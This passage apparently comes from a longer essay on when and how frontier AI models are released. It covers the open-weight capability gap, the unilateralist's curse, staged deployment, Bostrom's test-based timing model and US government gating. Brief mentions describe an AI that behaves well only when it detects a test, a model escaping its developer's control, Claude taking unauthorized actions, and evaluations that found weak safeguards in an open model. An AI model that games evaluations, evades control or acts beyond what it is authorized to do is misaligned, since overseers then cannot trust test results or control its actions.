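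The test can also miss small increases in risk that accumulate, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns about. If each release raises the risk of a serious attack by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but fifteen of them about double the risk. The test also covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out Bostrom's main concern, the closer race between developers.

Developers and governments still use the idea, but they don't always make the measurements it requires. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the strictest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. A White House plan for voluntary testing before release exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’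 models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

### The unilateralist's curse

The most optimistic developer decides for all the others, even if every developer weighs a release carefully and wants what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose the true value of publishing a certain kind of model is −1. Ten developers could each publish one, and each estimates the value with an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes if its own estimate is above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 82%.

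| Developers able to publish | Chance of release if it is worth −1 | Chance of release if it is worth +1 | Average value if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 40% | Over 99% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 82% | Over 99% | 0.09 |

As the number of developers grows, a good release becomes almost certain, but a bad one becomes nearly as likely. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

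Developers could avoid the curse by pooling their judgements. The average of ten independent estimates has an error of about 0.32, so the chance that it is positive when the true value is −1 is less than 0.1%. Developers could also each publish only if their own estimate was above 1.1, instead of above 0. The chance of a bad release would then fall back to 16%, while a good release would still happen more than 99% of the time.

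Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that all three concede history doesn't clearly support it. People who acted without general approval have often been right, and a rule against it could also suppress good releases. The objection is weaker when one mistake could be both permanent and catastrophic, because past successes are little evidence of how much harm that mistake would do.

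The 82% figure depends on the errors being independent and about as large as the value at stake. If all ten developers relied on the same evaluation and made the same error, the figure would be 16%. If the release were worth −3 and the errors stayed the same size, the figure would be about 1%. Clear evidence that a release is very dangerous therefore protects against the curse, but a heavy downside tail that nobody can measure does not, because the errors grow with the stakes.

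Developers also have motives besides the common good. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model for users Moonshot can't serve. If publishing brought each developer a private gain of 0.5, the chance of a bad release would rise from 82% to over 97%.

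### How far behind are open models?

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, including Moonshot's Kimi series, Z.ai's GLM series and DeepSeek's models. Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1, 2026, is the leading US open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. Government institutes and Epoch AI have made similar comparisons, including *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

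| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that open models are catching up. The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka also notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

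Open models can do harm despite the gap. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a leading closed model from seven months earlier, and a full run cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. The simulation had no active defenders, so it is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected networks.

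In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to attack software. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop an attack when the task had no malicious framing. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than US models. This is evidence of weak safeguards, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

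### What does withholding a model achieve?

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but that option is valuable only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. After that, the benefits and dangers arrive whatever the first developer does. AISI treats the period before then as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

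Suppose publishing a new model would bring benefits worth 2 a month for two years, until better models replace it. Misuse would cost 5 a month at first and 1 a month once defenders had prepared, which takes them six months with access to the model. The totals over the two years are:

| Strategy | No rival publishes | A rival publishes an equal model after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0 | 0 |
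| Give defenders access now, publish after six months | 18 | 9 |
| Give nobody access, publish after six months | −6 | −3 |

Each month of preparation before anyone publishes is worth 3, for up to six months. If a rival were going to publish an equal model tomorrow, waiting would be worth nothing. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, waiting is worse than publishing at once, because the same damage still happens later and users lose six months of benefits.

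The gap also means that developers face different decisions. A company whose model is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little benefit or harm by publishing it. If Anthropic or OpenAI published its best model, the gap would close at once, and defenders would lose up to six or seven months of preparation against cyberattacks.

### Delayed release or vetted access?

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model in closed or restricted form and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. This would reveal some problems, but a trial without substantial harm is weak evidence about misuse, because the developer's monitoring and safeguards are in place during the trial and attackers can remove them once the weights are public. Deliberately retraining the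 model to be dangerous, as OpenAI did, tests the potential for misuse more directly.

Under vetted access, the developer lets chosen outsiders use the model without publishing it. For its comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI tested three US models with some of their safeguards switched off, an option ordinary users don't have. Anthropic gave a few companies access to Mythos 5, its strongest model for cyber tasks, so they could repair critical software, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Analysts had not expected China to match Fable, the public model based on Mythos, until early 2027, but Kimi K3 appeared to come close in July 2026. Its results on hacking were weaker, so defenders had more time than its general scores suggested.

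Vetted access can provide much of the research and defensive benefit of open weights, and the developer can end it if something goes wrong. But it does little to spread power, because the developer chooses who gets access and can withdraw it. Someone who values openness mainly for research should usually prefer vetted access, while someone who mainly fears a monopoly has a reason to accept the greater risk of releasing the weights. Vetted access would spread power more if an independent body decided who got it, but the developer would still control the model itself.

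Neither approach helps much if defence takes years. Companies can repair software within months, but they can't develop, test and distribute vaccines against every pathogen that a model might help to design. A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous ability before publishing the model. Moonshot took cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while trying to keep its general coding skills. OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

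## How do the tails change the case for staged deployment?

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can release the model in steps and stop after any of them. Suppose a new model has an 80% chance of being safe. A full release is worth 100 if the model is safe and does harm of 1,000 if it is flawed. An immediate full release has an expected value of 80 − 200, or −120, so holding the model back would be better.

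Now suppose the developer gives the model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Harm is proportional to the number of users, each early step has a 50% chance of revealing a flaw, and each costs 2 in delayed benefits. A flawed model does 10 units of harm at the first step. Half the time it reaches the second step and does 100 more, and a quarter of the time it reaches everyone and does 1,000 more. The average is 310, so the expected value of staging is:

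0.8 × 96 − 0.2 × 310 = 14.8

Staging cuts the expected harm from 200 to 62 and gives up only 3.2 of the 80 units of expected benefit. As in the launch-or-wait example, a small delay lets the developer learn more while it can still stop, and here it has two chances to stop. If each step reduced the benefit by 2%, however large the benefit was, immediate release would be better only if success were worth more than about 4,300.

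### A policy instead of a date

Safety work makes a system less dangerous and lets people learn how dangerous it is. Bostrom models these two effects separately in his 2026 paper on timing. In his model, the chance that AGI would kill everyone when it first becomes possible is one of seven values: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Nobody knows which value is correct, and all are equally likely, so the average risk is 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk on the schedule he uses for pauses, quickly for the first 1.3 years and slowly after that.

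Developers run a test each time this work has cut the risk by another 20%. If the risk at that moment is *r*, the test fails with probability *r*. People then update by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each risk level by the chance that it would have produced the observed result and rescaling so that the seven probabilities add up to 100%.

The first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The last column below gives Bostrom's average delay before launch, counted from when the system first exists:

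| Starting risk | Probability after one pass | Probability after one failure | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 0.3% | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 23% | 1% | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 14% | 14% | 4.9 years |
| 80% | 9% | 23% | 7.3 years |
| 95% | 6% | 27% | 8.6 years |
| 99% | 5% | 28% | 8.9 years |

Without tests, people have to choose one delay for all seven cases. The best is 3.9 years, which is too long for the safest systems and too short for the most dangerous. With tests, the best plan specifies what to do after each possible result, so people launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures.

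Testing doesn't always mean waiting longer. Bostrom compares the best fixed delay with the best policy in eight scenarios, including these four:

| Safety work before the system exists | Yearly fall in risk from 1.3 to 6.3 years | Fixed delay: average wait and risk at launch | With tests: average wait and risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.9 years, 22.9% | 5.05 years, 20.6% |
| None | 10% | 6.3 years, 15.4% | 4.2 years, 16.9% |
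| 5 years, cutting risk by 10% a year | 10% | 1.5 years, 15.1% | 3.0 years, 11.5% |
| 20 years, cutting risk by 10% a year | 10% | 0.3 years, 4.2% | 0.25 years, 4.2% |

In the first scenario, tests lengthen the average wait, but mostly for dangerous systems, where an early launch would have brought less benefit. In the second, tests bring the average launch forward by two years and slightly raise the average risk. People still benefit, because about 5% of them would have died in those two years. In the last scenario, tests add almost nothing because 20 years of earlier work have already removed most of the risk.

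The risks at launch are still very high because the model counts only people alive now, who are ageing while they wait. After 8.9 years in the first scenario, safety work would have lowered a 99% initial risk only to about 38%, and further work would remove just 2% of the remaining risk each year. Someone who also cared about future generations would follow a similar policy but set a much stricter standard for launching.

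### What the tests can and can't tell apart

Bostrom describes the tests as better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk level, which stays fixed, and that two levels are equally likely at the start. If the levels are 10% and 80%, three passes in a row make the lower one about 91 times as likely as the higher. If they are 10% and 20%, three passes make the lower one only about 1.4 times as likely, and it takes 20 in a row to make it ten times as likely.

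Developers in the model get fewer than 20 tests. In the first scenario, the tests come after about 2 months, 7 months, 20 months and 6 years. The next would come after almost 17 years, because each test requires more safety progress. Yet for a population of eight billion, the difference between a 10% and a 20% risk is 800 million expected deaths.

Two test passes lower the average risk to about 13% but leave a heavy downside tail. There is still a one in ten chance that the system is one of the three most dangerous kinds, and those kinds account for 43% of the remaining risk.

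Tests increase expected utility by only 3.6% in the first scenario and less in the others. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on next. But real tests could be worse than his in that their results may not be independent, as he assumes. A system that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass all of them whatever its true risk.

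### From GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

Developers began staging releases long before their systems could threaten anyone's survival. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of its GPT-2 language model, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

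Each step gave researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it. Because the weights were public, OpenAI could cancel later steps but couldn't undo earlier ones. By August, two computer science graduates had published their own model as large as the one planned for the final step, so canceling that step would no longer have kept a model of that size from the public. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access online, which let it cut off users.

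In 2023, companies began to tie such steps to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a model may not pass until its developer has matching safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. As in Bostrom's policy, the next step depends on a result instead of a date. But most of these tests measure what a model could do, whereas his measure the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Ability is easier to test, but a model may never use a dangerous ability it has.

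Anthropic now uses both conditions and fixed delays. At the end of November 2026, it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is due to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic can use that time to learn whether the filters work, and it alone decides when they are good enough.

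Anthropic waits a fixed 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the delay is meant to give researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. Anthropic can also stop the model from being used for this research, but the wait adds little safety unless Anthropic extends it when researchers find a problem.

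Bostrom's schedule is invented but shows the scale. In it, 14 days of safety work would remove about 4.5% of the risk, and the first test would come after 68 days. The 68-day wait falls within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He would also let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without enough improvement in safety, so developers would no longer be the only ones evaluating their own results.

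Anthropic has already used a condition of this kind internally. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work by the start of September. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defends the same principle in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), arguing that pacing means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a set delay.

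### When the government holds the gate

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. To lawfully require approval, the administration would have needed to invoke an existing statute or get a new law from Congress, according to Just Security.

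Within weeks, the government was stopping releases anyway. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the ban chaotic. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few organizations that the government had vetted. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not planned to restrict the models but did so at the White House's request. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the voluntary program is really an involuntary system of prior approval.

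A limited release of this kind can show how trusted users use a model and what flaws they find, while keeping it from most attackers. Both OpenAI and, in practice, the White House could have stopped the wider release of GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default".

The administration reportedly finished its framework for the 30-day access in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Government testers may learn a great deal in 30 days, but outsiders cannot tell which results would stop a release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that it is unclear even which models the framework covers. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering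 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

An outside gatekeeper addresses the main weakness of voluntary stages, which is that the developer profits from moving to the next stage. But if the rules are secret, developers can't prepare for them, and the public can't check whether officials are blocking dangerous models or punishing companies they dislike.

### Where staging fails

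The opening example assumed that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, but some harms appear only at scale. A trial with a few vetted companies can't show what happens when millions of AI agents bargain with one another. If the flaw in the example did no harm and left no sign until everyone had the model, the two early steps would not reveal it. Staging would then be worth 76.8 − 200, or −123.2, slightly worse than releasing the model to everyone at once.

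The result is the same if a single copy can cause all the harm. A model that could escape its developer's control, or help one user start a pandemic, might do all 1,000 units of harm at the first step. Limiting the audience is therefore a poor defence against the worst harms, though it works well against ordinary ones. The heavier the downside tail, the earlier the first checkpoint has to come, ideally before the developer's own staff use the model freely.

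Most of the measures so far control release to the public, although developers use their models long before that. Anthropic's earlier pause on some training followed unauthorized actions by Claude. Pausing general release does nothing about such risks, and it can leave outsiders knowing less about the newest systems. The 14-day wait applies to internal use only for research that improves later models. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', who could notice problems before release.

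Competition can weaken the conditions for moving to the next step. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the opening example, where a developer finds flaws half the time at each step, staging is better than never releasing the model only if the developer acts on at least about seven in eight of its findings. That leaves little room for a developer to lower its standards whenever a rival moves ahead.

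Delay also harms people who need the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die each day, or 2.4 million in 14 days. If a two-week wait postponed every future cure by two weeks and removed 4.5% of the extinction risk, as on Bostrom's schedule, it would prevent about 72 million expected deaths at a starting risk of 20%. It would cause more deaths than it prevented only if the starting risk were below about 0.7%, so the case for a wait this short is strong as long as people use the time for safety work.

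Many short delays can add up, though, and each one creates an opportunity for another. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but could keep putting it off for another minute. Developers can reduce the harm from waiting by choosing who gets access first. The government chose the first users of GPT-5.6 because it trusted them, but a developer could also give early access to hospitals and medical researchers.

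A partial rollout can itself be dangerous if attackers get useful tools before defenders have stronger ones. Bostrom considers a case in which partially deployed systems double the death rate before the final launch. In that case, if AGI already exists and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to about 7 months.

### The case for releasing early and widely

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", releasing each new model to the public soon after the last so that people and institutions can adapt gradually. Bostrom makes the related point that a pause could take away the world's chance to learn from living with weaker systems first.

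Wide use also reveals rare flaws. If a flaw appears once in 100,000 uses, a trial with 1,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing it, whereas a million uses would almost certainly reveal it. Schools, employers and courts can learn how to respond to a system only when it is in real use, as Gans argues about learning from adoption.

This is also staged deployment, but the steps are between models instead of between groups of users. It works well if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because one model's faults are then a good guide to the next one's. Anthropic's pause on general release works against this, because smaller-scale research continues during the pause and the public may face a larger jump in capability when it ends.

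The million uses that reveal the rare flaw would also trigger it about ten times. That is acceptable if the flaw produces bad legal advice or a faulty program that someone can repair. If it could produce an engineered pandemic, people need to find it before release, even if they must rely on tests that miss a great deal.
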